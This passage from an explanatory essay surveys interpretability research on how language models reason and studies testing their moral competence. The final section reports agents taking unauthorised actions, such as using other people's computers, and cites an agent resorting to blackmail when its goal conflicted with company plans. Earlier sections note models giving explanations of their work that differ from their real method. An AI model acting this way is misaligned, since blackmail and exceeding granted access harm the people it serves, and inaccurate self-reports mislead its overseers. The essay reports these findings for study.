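- the other worked out from the 6 and the 9 that the total ends in 5.

Together these give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, and explanations of it are common in the text that models learn from. The model had evidently learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it.

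Other language models seem to add in a similarly unfamiliar way. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that they represent numbers on a helix, shaped like a coiled spring. The position along the helix gives the number's approximate size, and the position around a coil works like the hand of a clock. On a dial with ten marks, 36 points to 6 and 59 points to 9. Moving the hand forward nine marks from 6 takes it past the top to 5, the last digit of their sum, 95.

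The addition case shows that a model can give the same answers and explanation as people while using different steps. It doesn't show that the model failed to reason, since an unfamiliar method can still be competent.

At a coarser level, the steps inside models can look more like human reasoning. *How Transformers Solve Propositional Logic Problems* (2024) traced how two models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, answered simple logic problems. It describes their strategies as surprisingly similar to each other and "human-like". But likeness at this level is expected, because any system that applies a rule must find the rule, find the facts it applies to and combine them. Tracing methods are also limited; Lindsey and colleagues said theirs gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

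### Words a model is ready to use

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026), a larger study, looked for a common form in which models hold their intermediate steps, working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was inspired by global workspace theory, which holds that separate specialised systems do most of the brain's work, and that a person becomes conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that all those systems can draw from.

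People can usually put such information into words, so the researchers began by looking for activations that would make the model more likely to say a particular word. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a tiny change in the activations h at one layer affects the final layer, for the same token and for later ones:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The method averages over positions in a thousand texts to find directions that generally make the model ready to use a word, even if it never does. Without the averaging, the method would pick out whatever happened to lead to the word in one particular text. The researchers call the set of combinations of a few of these directions the J-space.

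In one test, researchers gave the model the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Halfway through the network, the lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations, leaving everything else unchanged, and the model's answer went from 8 to 6. On 50 such questions, swaps like this produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

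A single swap can also change several conclusions. When the researchers exchanged France for China, the model gave China's capital, language and continent instead of France's. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the method produced the expected answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when they doubled the strength of the change. It worked best for countries and badly for numbers.

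These experiments come close to directly testing whether a system draws a conclusion because certain information supports it. When the researchers changed the information, the model's conclusion changed to the one the new information supports. A lookup table could pass a similar test that changed only its input, but the researchers changed an intermediate step inside a network far too small to store an answer to every possible question. The models therefore do some reasoning, in the broad sense of the word. The evidence is strongest for short inferences about familiar facts.

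The J-space also held plans. The researchers asked the model to continue a couplet whose first line ended in "night", and its J-space contained "fight" before it wrote the second line, which ended in "the coming fight". When they replaced "fight" with "light" in the J-space, the line ended in "the morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, so the model had been choosing its words to fit the ending, somewhat as the chess network takes account of future moves.

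The steps of longer calculations are also visible inside the model. While Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. A person would reach the same numbers in the same order. But the addition of 36 and 59 involved two routes that no schoolchild uses, so a model's steps can resemble a person's at one level of detail and differ at a finer one.

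### What the model does without it

The model can do some things without the J-space. The researchers gave it passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It needed the J-space to answer questions about the language but not to write in it, much as a native speaker follows grammar rules that she would have to stop and think about to state.

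Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the strongest J-space contents together. The model could still classify sentences, recall simple facts and find answers in a text, but under the heaviest suppression its score on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less if the model could write out its working. This is evidence that a chain of thought can hold results that the network uses and would otherwise have to keep in its activations.

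When the same approach was applied to honesty, suppressing words such as "ethical" undid most of the improvement that a new kind of training had produced on one test.

### Objections to the workspace

Gurnee and colleagues used a control to test whether their results simply reflected how they chose the J-space directions. Directions chosen because they make a model say certain words would be expected to change what it says when altered. For the control, the researchers used another method to find the activations that represented an unspoken intermediate step, then divided them into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 10 to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the model's answer on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the much larger outside part changed the answer on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers prevented this swap from altering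 the J-space.

The direction for "spider" might also contain a little of "8", in which case the swap would be changing the answer directly. The researchers found that swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had the answer. Anthropic invited outside scientists to comment on the study. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how language models work internally, repeated the main experiments on another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He confirmed the core findings, though on some questions swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept. He is convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, but he expects the lens to miss some of what that memory holds and to show some things that aren't in it.

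One reason is that the lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token. It also lists concepts without showing how they fit together. The words "nurse", "resident" and "blame" might appear in the list regardless of who blames whom, and much moral reasoning depends on differences like that.

It is also unclear whether the J-space is one thing. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI, think Gurnee and colleagues have good evidence for a set of representations that the model can use flexibly. They are less sure that these form a single stream, in which each item affects what enters next. The concepts that help with arithmetic might have little to do with those that help with stories, even if the lens can find both. A workspace in the full sense of the theory would also have to connect specialised systems that work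 separately, and nobody has shown this in these models.

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory. Their *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) calls the study a landmark in consciousness research, but also lists large differences in mechanism between language models and brains. The brain keeps a thought active by sending signals round in loops, whereas a language model sends information through its layers in one direction. Their theory predicts that the brain's workspace has special nerve cells with long connections, while the J-space uses the same units as the rest of the model. A model can also look back at every earlier token in a conversation, whereas people forget most of what they hear within seconds.

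### Do models make human mistakes?

Mistakes can reveal more than correct answers about the steps used to reach them. Two pupils who both write the correct sum, 95, may have used any method, but if both write 85, they probably forgot to carry.

Language models make some of the same mistakes as people. People tend to accept a bad argument if they believe its conclusion. For example, "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" sounds reasonable, but the same reasoning would make roses mammals. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues found this tendency in several models in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024). When Gurnee and colleagues told a model to ignore a concept while it copied out a sentence, the concept still appeared in its J-space more often than if they had never mentioned it. People have the same trouble when they try not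 to think of a white bear. Dehaene and Naccache add that a model does somewhat worse at arithmetic if it has to keep a concept in mind at the same time, although its capacity may be larger than a person's.

Other mistakes are less human. In 2023, McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which each letter had been moved a fixed number of places through the alphabet. It got 51% right when the decoded message was likely English text, but only 13% when it was unlikely. A careful person shifting the letters one by one would do equally well on both. GPT-4 seems to have relied partly on guessing the message. It is an old model, but the case shows how training a system to predict text can lead it to make mistakes.

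That training also makes the familiar mistakes harder to interpret, because models learn from text written by people who accept bad arguments for conclusions they believe. A model could pick up this habit while using quite different steps from theirs, just as it picked up the schoolgirl's explanation of addition.

The same difficulty arises with Centaur, a language model presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025). Its developers further trained a language model on Psych-101, a collection of results from 160 psychology experiments in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. They described each experiment in words and trained the model to predict each participant's next choice. It predicted people's responses better than existing psychological models did in 159 of the 160 experiments.

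Critics accept that Centaur predicts well but deny that it explains much. *Centaur: A model without a theory* considers the collection of experiments a valuable resource but rejects the claim that the model contributes to a general theory of the mind. According to Science (2025), critics note that Centaur can recall far more digits than any person and give superhuman reaction times. This suggests that its good predictions depend on staying close to the experiments it learned from.

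Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking* describes a later study that tested this more directly. Researchers replaced the task description with an instruction to choose option A, but Centaur often kept choosing the answers that had been right in the original task. A person would have followed the new instruction, so in these cases Centaur was probably relying on patterns in the answer options without using the question.

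Centaur may predict people's choices without capturing the reasons for them, much as a nurse who has worked with the same doctor for years may predict most of his prescriptions without knowing why he chooses them. Its predictions can help psychologists even if it doesn't go through the steps that people go through. Binz and colleagues used them to find choices that a simple, explicit theory got wrong, and improved the theory until it predicted as well as Centaur did.

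### Why this leaves experience open

The study by Gurnee and colleagues uses the word "conscious" more than 200 times, according to Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026). But the study concerns only what the philosopher Ned Block called access consciousness. A mental state is access conscious if its content is freely available for reasoning, speech and the control of action. In 1995, Block distinguished this from phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience, because he thought people might have experiences they can't report. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether their models have experiences.

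One experiment shows where Sonnet 4.5's language about experience comes from, but not whether the model has experiences. When researchers asked it to describe its stream of consciousness, it normally wrote about itself in terms of sensations and feelings. With part of the J-space suppressed, it still wrote fluently, but in a detached and mechanical way. The same thing happened when it described somebody else, such as a person opening a letter from a friend who hadn't written for years. Since the model wasn't that person, the change in its writing doesn't show that the suppression switched off an experience of its own.

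People interpret the results differently depending on their theory of consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache think that being conscious of something means having it available in a workspace. They expect the seemingly separate question of what the experience is like to disappear once scientists understand the process well enough. On their view, evidence of a workspace is evidence of consciousness, although they think a model's sense of itself must be very unlike a person's, since the model has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations.

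Erik Hoel, another neuroscientist, rejects the whole approach in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, arguing that the J-space gives no testable way to track consciousness. As *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* summarises his case, Gurnee and colleagues kept only the features of a workspace that naturally go with being able to report something, and dropped most of the rest. This is a good objection to treating the J-space as a detector of experience. It is a much weaker objection to the experiments on reasoning, because whether "spider" leads to "8" doesn't depend on any theory of consciousness.

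Butlin and his colleagues consider the study the most significant evidence of consciousness yet found inside language models, but remain highly uncertain whether these models have experiences. They note that scientists developed global workspace theory mainly by comparing what people are conscious of with what they process unconsciously. Such comparisons can't reveal a requirement for consciousness that is present in both cases. If experience also requires living cells or a brain that regulates a body, the theory could be right about all humans but wrong about a machine, even one with a perfect workspace. Hugging Face's *J-Space* notes that the findings don't show that Claude lacks experience either.

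## Tests of moral competence in current AI systems

Language models can draw conclusions from information, whether or not they experience anything. If moral competence across a wide range of situations takes a lot of intelligence, the models that reason best should also handle moral problems best. To check this, researchers have to decide what a good answer is and then give the same problems to models of very different ability.

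### Copying a good answer

According to UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, recent studies found that many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to a human's, and even to that of The Ethicist, a New York Times column. Some researchers concluded that language models have moral expertise. The philosopher Joshua May thinks this assumes too much. In 2026, May, Julia Haas and other researchers, some of them at Google DeepMind, published a paper in Nature on how to test for moral competence as well as moral performance.

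Haas and colleagues count a model as competent only if it gives appropriate answers because of the relevant moral considerations, which is roughly the grounds condition. This is hard to test partly because a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, which they call the facsimile problem. Training data includes most of the moral problems that philosophers and psychologists have devised, along with people's answers, so a good answer may be a copy. Haas and colleagues therefore want new questions that a model can't answer by predicting what people expect to hear. One of their examples involves an artificial insemination that would create very unusual family relationships. A model that had only learned to associate such relationships with incest might condemn the procedure as incest, although no relatives would have had sex.

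Moral competence is also hard to test because moral decisions depend on many features at once. Haas and colleagues propose changing one feature at a time. Lying to one's husband is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party, so adding the party should change the model's answer, while moving the lie from Monday to Tuesday should not. Researchers should also vary the wording and format, because some models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they chose from a list or replied briefly in their own words. Norms also differ between cultures, and better test design can't remove those differences, so Haas and colleagues think different cultures may need separate tests.

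No real model can store answers to questions that nobody has written yet, so passing these tests would be good evidence that a model's answers depend on the right features. Haas and colleagues want this evidence because competence is probably the best sign that a model will keep performing well in widespread use. May doesn't believe that current systems have this competence, though he thinks future ones might.

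### Noticing what matters

Most existing tests ask whether a model's judgments match people's, a focus that Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar criticise in *Beyond Verdicts*. A program that perfectly predicted how people answer maths questions would copy their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, and nobody would call it good at maths. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), who draw this comparison in *Discerning What Matters*, instead asked models and people to do five things with each of several stories:

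- pick out the morally relevant features;
- say how important each feature is;
- explain why it matters;
- combine these reasons into a judgment;
- say what further information would help.

The first experiment used 12 stories from published research. Six language models responded to them, as did 22 members of the public, and the researchers kept the best human response to each story. Then 590 other people compared responses two at a time and chose the better one on each of the five tasks. From these choices, Kilov and colleagues estimated how far each model's skill, β, lay above or below that of the human responses. The chance that a judge prefers the model is

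1 / (1 + e^(−β))

so a β of zero means an even contest. GPT-4o was best at picking out relevant features, with a β of 0.33, which gives it a 58% chance of winning. No model did significantly worse than people on any of the five tasks.

But published stories make the important features easier to identify, because they leave out irrelevant details and use words like "steal" that show what is at stake. For a second experiment, Kilov and colleagues prepared 12 new stories that avoided such words and mixed the important features with irrelevant details. This time, three of the six models were significantly worse than people at identifying the important features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's β fell from 0.14 to −0.35, so its chance of winning fell from 53% to 41%. The other three models, including GPT-4o, did not differ significantly from people.

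The drop is real but modest, and the researchers compared the models with only the best human responses. The professional philosophers in the second experiment did no better than other people. Either their training didn't help with these stories, or the judges, who were members of the public, couldn't see that it had. The models are also old by now. Still, the result fits the case of the dizzy resident, in which the hard part is noticing that a passing remark matters. The models had no significant disadvantage in explaining why features mattered or in reaching a judgment.

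### Checklists written by philosophers

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test. For it, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote checklists for 1,000 dilemmas, and a second expert reviewed each checklist. In one dilemma, someone wonders whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked. In another, an AI research agent could bend the reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Each checklist has at least 20 criteria, such as naming a consideration or recommending a workable action, and each criterion has a weight from −3, for something very harmful to an answer, to +3, for something essential. Another language model then decides which criteria a response meets.

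Chiu and colleagues mainly scored the models' chains of thought. On average, the models satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against one another. In a dilemma about AI chess tutors, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short in ordinary causal thinking more than in ethics when it missed that students who relied on the tutor might think less for themselves and do worse in their next tournament.

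More capable models did not consistently score higher. Chiu and colleagues compared larger and smaller models from five families, and the largest model never scored highest in its family. Across all the models, the scores barely correlated with results on tests of maths, coding and general reasoning.

This is weak evidence against the intelligence claim. Smaller models tended to write longer chains of thought, which gave them more chances to meet each criterion. When Chiu and colleagues corrected for length, the largest model came first in four of the five families. The study also covered only 14 models, so a measured correlation of 0.2 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.7.

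### Small models with good lists

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, object that the philosophers and the models were given different tasks. The philosophers wrote checklists of what a good answer should contain, while the models had to write an answer, and a coherent answer to a dilemma rarely mentions everything relevant. Zhu and Lazar therefore had models write checklists for 100 of the dilemmas and used the same automated judge to measure how much of each philosopher's checklist the model's checklist covered. The table compares this coverage with the models' scores for ordinary answers to the same dilemmas.

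| Model | Score for its written answer | Philosophers' points covered by its checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 85.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |

The last four models are very small by current standards, with between three and eight billion parameters each, yet their checklists were almost as complete as those of the leading models. Identifying the kinds of things that matter in a dilemma therefore seems to require little of the ability that separates the best models from the rest. A model can learn much of this from what people write about right and wrong.

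The leading models' written answers score 10 to 18 points higher than the small models', which seems to favour the intelligence claim, but the small models in the table are also older. Zhu and Lazar scored two newer small models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3.5 9B, on all 500 public dilemmas. These models' written answers got 69.7% and 72.4%, about the same as the 70.9% average for 13 models that were mostly far larger. Better training can apparently make up for small size on this kind of task.

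Zhu and Lazar also blame the checklists for the low scores. The philosophers were supposed to include only what most good answers would contain, and to put one point in each criterion. Some criteria broke these rules, for example by requiring a solution to be both "suitable" and "humane". GPT-5.4 flagged 44% of the criteria as too specific and proposed new wordings, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. With the new wordings, the average score rose from 70.9% to 89.3%. In a smaller test of twelve leading models, RIET Lab also traced a large share of the low scores to the format of the answers and the framing of the task.

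Some of the original criteria were probably unfair, but the broader ones that replaced them are also easier to meet. Under the rewritten criteria, every model scored between 84% and 92%. Because all the models did so well, the test can't show whether moral competence rises with intelligence.

### What an automated judge can miss

These results depend on how accurately a language model judges whether an answer makes the same point as a criterion. Chiu and colleagues scored possible judges against human experts using F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalises both overlooked criteria and wrongly credited ones. The judge they chose scored about 76 for the group of answers it handled worst. A slightly better one scored 77 but cost 80 times as much to run. Two human experts also disagreed on some criteria.

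The judge could distort a comparison between models by accepting vague points as covering precise ones. For example, "Considers how the decision affects everyone involved" could pass for dozens of more specific criteria. This is a greater risk than errors that go equally in all directions, which would do little harm to the comparison. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is suspicious. A useful check would be to score a checklist that a model had written for a different dilemma. If that also covered most of the philosophers' points, the high figures would show only that the models can reproduce what moral checklists usually contain.

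Across 100 dilemmas chosen to favour the philosophers, 5,748 points appeared only in the models' checklists and 2,542 only in the philosophers'. But almost half of the models' extra points were about practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way. The philosophers had fewer extra points overall, but more about effects on careers, money and reputations, on institutions, and on relationships. A care robot needs this kind of specific thinking to recognise that a dizzy resident may fall.

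Zhu and Lazar caution that without people's answers to the same dilemmas, nobody can say whether a score of 60% is good. As one check on their own test, Chiu and colleagues had experts write high-quality reasoning about 30 of the dilemmas, in around 500 words each. These pieces averaged only 0.53 to 0.55 out of a possible 1. Scores well below 1 are therefore poor evidence that models reason badly.

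### The same dilemma in different words

A model could list all the right considerations and still let something else determine its decision. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested what models do when they act as agents. Because people disagree about which decisions are right, they looked for consistency, which they measured with four conditions:

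- Verdict stability: rewording a situation without changing anything morally relevant should not change the decision.
- Monotonicity: as one kind of harm or risk grows, the decision may switch, but it should not swing back and forth.
- Decisiveness: the agent should not act about half the time and hold back the other half.
- Pareto viability: if everyone affected prefers one option and the relevant authorities permit it, the agent should choose it.

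Libert and colleagues tested nine leading models on three dilemmas. In the first, an agent monitoring a chemical plant detects a leak. An engineer asks it to intervene, but its instructions require it to wait for a manager's approval. In the second, a support agent can recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a financial company's agent can answer a customer's question about data or just send a link to the privacy policy. The researchers wrote each dilemma with five wordings and five levels of stakes, and ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times.

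An example with invented figures shows how they calculate stability. Suppose that at one level of stakes, the agent stops the leak in 10%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 90% of runs, depending on the wording.

1. The average rate is 0.5. The squared distances from it are 0.16, 0.09, 0, 0.09 and 0.16, which add up to 0.5. Dividing by four, one less than the number of wordings, gives a variance of 0.125.
2. Luck would produce some of this variance even if the wording made no difference. With 100 runs for each wording, luck accounts for 0.5 × 0.5 / 100 = 0.0025, which leaves 0.1225.
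3. The largest possible variance for five rates is 0.3, which occurs when the agent always acts under two or three of the wordings and never under the rest.
4. Stability compares the two:

S = 1 − √(0.1225 / 0.3) ≈ 0.36

An agent that ignored the wording would score 1. The full measure averages the variance over all five levels of stakes, then takes the square root.

In the real results, the largest shift was in Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose rates at one level of stakes differed by 99 percentage points between wordings. Eight of the nine models had a difference of more than 50 points in at least one dilemma, which is a larger effect of wording than any moral theory would justify.

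Libert and colleagues combine the scores for the four conditions into one competence score by multiplying them and taking the fourth root. Kimi K2.6 had the highest average, at 0.75, and GPT-5.4 had the lowest, at 0.53. Success in one dilemma did not carry over to the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical leak but 0.21 on the financial company. Llama 3.3, one of the weaker models, scored a perfect 1.00 on the leak and had a higher average than GPT-5.4.

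### Consistency is cheap for simple machines

The low scores partly reflect how the measures work. Decisiveness uses the average rate p across all five wordings:

D = 1 − 4p(1 − p)

again averaged over the levels of stakes. An agent that always acted under two wordings and never under the other three would have p = 0.4 and D = 0.04, though anyone who knew the wording could predict its decision perfectly. The combined score would then penalise the same fault twice. Libert and colleagues say that in the financial dilemma, the same prompt led to opposite decisions about half the time. Rates averaged over different prompts can't establish that.

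A high score doesn't prove much competence either. The Andersons' care robot would score perfectly on stability, because it works from an overseer's figures and doesn't read any wording. An agent that always did whatever someone with authority had last approved could satisfy all four conditions. Some smaller models did well on the chemical leak by siding with the engineer regardless of the stakes. Libert and colleagues treat the four conditions as a minimum and warn that training models to meet them might make the models rigid.

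Claude Sonnet 4.6 was too rigid in the financial dilemma. It was perfectly decisive and nearly always told the customer what the documents said. It kept doing so even after the legal team reported errors in the documents and the customer said he would rather read the policy online. GPT-5.4 was inconsistent in the ambiguous versions of the same dilemma but chose correctly every time the facts made the right choice clear.

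Strong moral competence requires consistent decisions across a wide range of situations. Simple machines can be consistent across a narrow range, while language models cover an enormous range but aren't consistent. Human decisions also shift with wording, and Libert and colleagues didn't test people on these dilemmas, so the results don't show that models are less consistent than people. But a company may run thousands of copies of one model with the same wording in their instructions, so they could all make the same mistake.

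### Ranking wrongs

Anyone who weighs one wrong against another should be able to rank them. Suppose a model rates whipping a pony as worse than faking an injury at football, and faking an injury as worse than walking out on one's boss. It should then rate whipping the pony as worse than walking out. Logicians call this property transitivity. If a model's judgments form a cycle, no scale of wrongness could have produced them.

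Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested five models for transitivity. They formed 21 pairs from seven kinds of wrong: physical harm, emotional harm, unfairness, restricting freedom, defying authority, disloyalty, and violating purity or sanctity. They wrote each pair at six levels of severity and in both orders, and asked which act was worse. They recorded the probability that the model gave to each option instead of collecting many answers. This produced 60 complete sets of choices, 12 for each model, to which they applied three tests.

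| Test | What it requires | Sets that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | One ranking fits every pair with a probability of at least 50% | 36 of 60 |
| Strict | One ranking fits every pair with a probability of at least 90% | 8 of 60 |
| Mixture | The probabilities could come from picking one of several rankings each time | 13 of 60 |

Haas and colleagues argue that a model used all over the world should be able to hold several sets of moral commitments, which could lead it to use different rankings on different occasions. The low pass rate on the mixture test is evidence that these models were not switching between rankings in an orderly way.

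The models look better on the weak test than in Wasson and colleagues' conclusions. There are about two million (2²¹) ways to choose between the members of 21 pairs, and only 5,040 of them fit a ranking of the seven wrongs. Random choices would therefore pass about once in 400 attempts, while the models passed in 60% of cases. But some of this consistency might have nothing to do with morality. If the pairs always list the wrongs in the same order, a model that always chose the first option would produce a perfect ranking, and reversing the order within each pair would reverse that ranking.

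Something like this may have happened with Grok. At one level of severity, it ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs, but when the researchers reversed the order of the two options in each pair, physical harm fell to second from last. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the places where it broke down, in 26 of 30 comparisons. That count includes small changes, such as two adjacent wrongs trading places, but even those should not depend on the order of the options.

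Averaging hid most of these problems. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the weak and the mixture tests. All four ranked physical harm first and disloyalty last, as most people do. Gemini passed the mixture test after averaging, although it had failed that test in all 12 sets. Studies that report only averages can therefore find a neat system of values that the model uses in no particular situation.

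GPT-5.2 was the most consistent model by a wide margin, passing the weak test in 10 of its 12 sets and the strict test in six. Its successor, GPT-5.4, came last in the study by Libert and colleagues. The two studies measured different things, and neither was large enough to establish whether consistency improves with ability.

### Does reasoning first help?

The best way to find out whether explicit reasoning improves moral decisions is to give one model the same dilemmas with and without chain-of-thought reasoning. The evidence from these studies is more indirect. Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off in all five models because their method requires the probabilities before the model writes anything else. They leave open whether reasoning would have made the choices more transitive.

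Kilov and colleagues included both OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, and its GPT-4o, which answers directly. On the published stories, GPT-4o did significantly better than people on four of the five tasks, and o1 on only two. On the new stories, neither model differed significantly from people at picking out or weighing the features that mattered. The comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models may differ in other ways, but it shows no sign of a large benefit.

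Chiu and colleagues compared the quality of models' chains of thought with the quality of their final answers. The correlation was 0.21, or 0.47 after correcting for length, and neither was statistically significant. One would expect a stronger correlation if chains of thought largely determined the answers, although a chain of thought can also be an inaccurate account of how a model reached its answer.

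Reasoning could plausibly help. A model that must answer at once has a single pass through its layers to compare two wrongs. If it could write first, it might consider the options in both orders and notice that its preference depends on which comes first. Zhu and Lazar's results suggest that the small models could also draw up a checklist before deciding, since they made many more relevant points in checklists than in answers, though considering more points doesn't guarantee a better decision.

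However, a model could use its chain of thought to defend its first answer, as Haidt thinks people usually do. Reinforcement learning discourages this in maths, but few moral questions have answers that a program can check. This may be why Chiu and colleagues found that models' progress in maths and coding had not fully carried over to moral problems.

An experiment on one model would have to measure both whether reasoning makes its decisions more stable under rewording and whether it makes them more responsive to facts that matter, such as the legal team's warning about the documents. If reasoning only made the decisions more stable, it would not have made the model more competent.

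### When capable agents overstep

METR reported in August 2026 that highly capable agents had taken unauthorised actions. Agents can now complete long and difficult software tasks, so a lack of general ability probably does not explain these actions. The agents may have lacked some part of moral competence.

Current AI models probably don't lack knowledge of norms or moral vocabulary, two of Malle and Scheutz's five components of moral competence. Even small models can list most of what philosophers consider relevant in a dilemma, and a leading model could easily explain why people shouldn't use other people's computers without permission.

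A failure to notice is more plausible. An agent in the middle of a task sees file names, passwords and error messages, with nothing to mark the ones that matter morally. This is much more like Kilov and colleagues' second set of stories than their first. Libert and colleagues cite a study in which models were significantly more likely to use tools for dangerous purposes when the tools had names that sounded more harmless. The models may have been relying on the names to identify what was dangerous.

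An agent might also notice the problem and go ahead anyway, much as the chess network sometimes overrides its own look-ahead. In another study that Libert and colleagues cite, researchers gave an agent a goal that conflicted with the company's plans and an opportunity for blackmail. Replacing the agent's name with "the AI system" changed how often it resorted to blackmail more than removing the conflict did, even though the conflict should have been its main reason.

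Researchers could distinguish these failures by pausing an agent just before it takes an unauthorised step and asking a copy of it to describe what it is about to do. If the copy doesn't mention that the computer belongs to someone else, the agent may never have noticed. If the copy says that the step is forbidden and the agent still takes it, the agent has failed to act on its judgement. The question would have to be neutral, because asking whether the step is allowed would alert the copy to something the agent might have missed.
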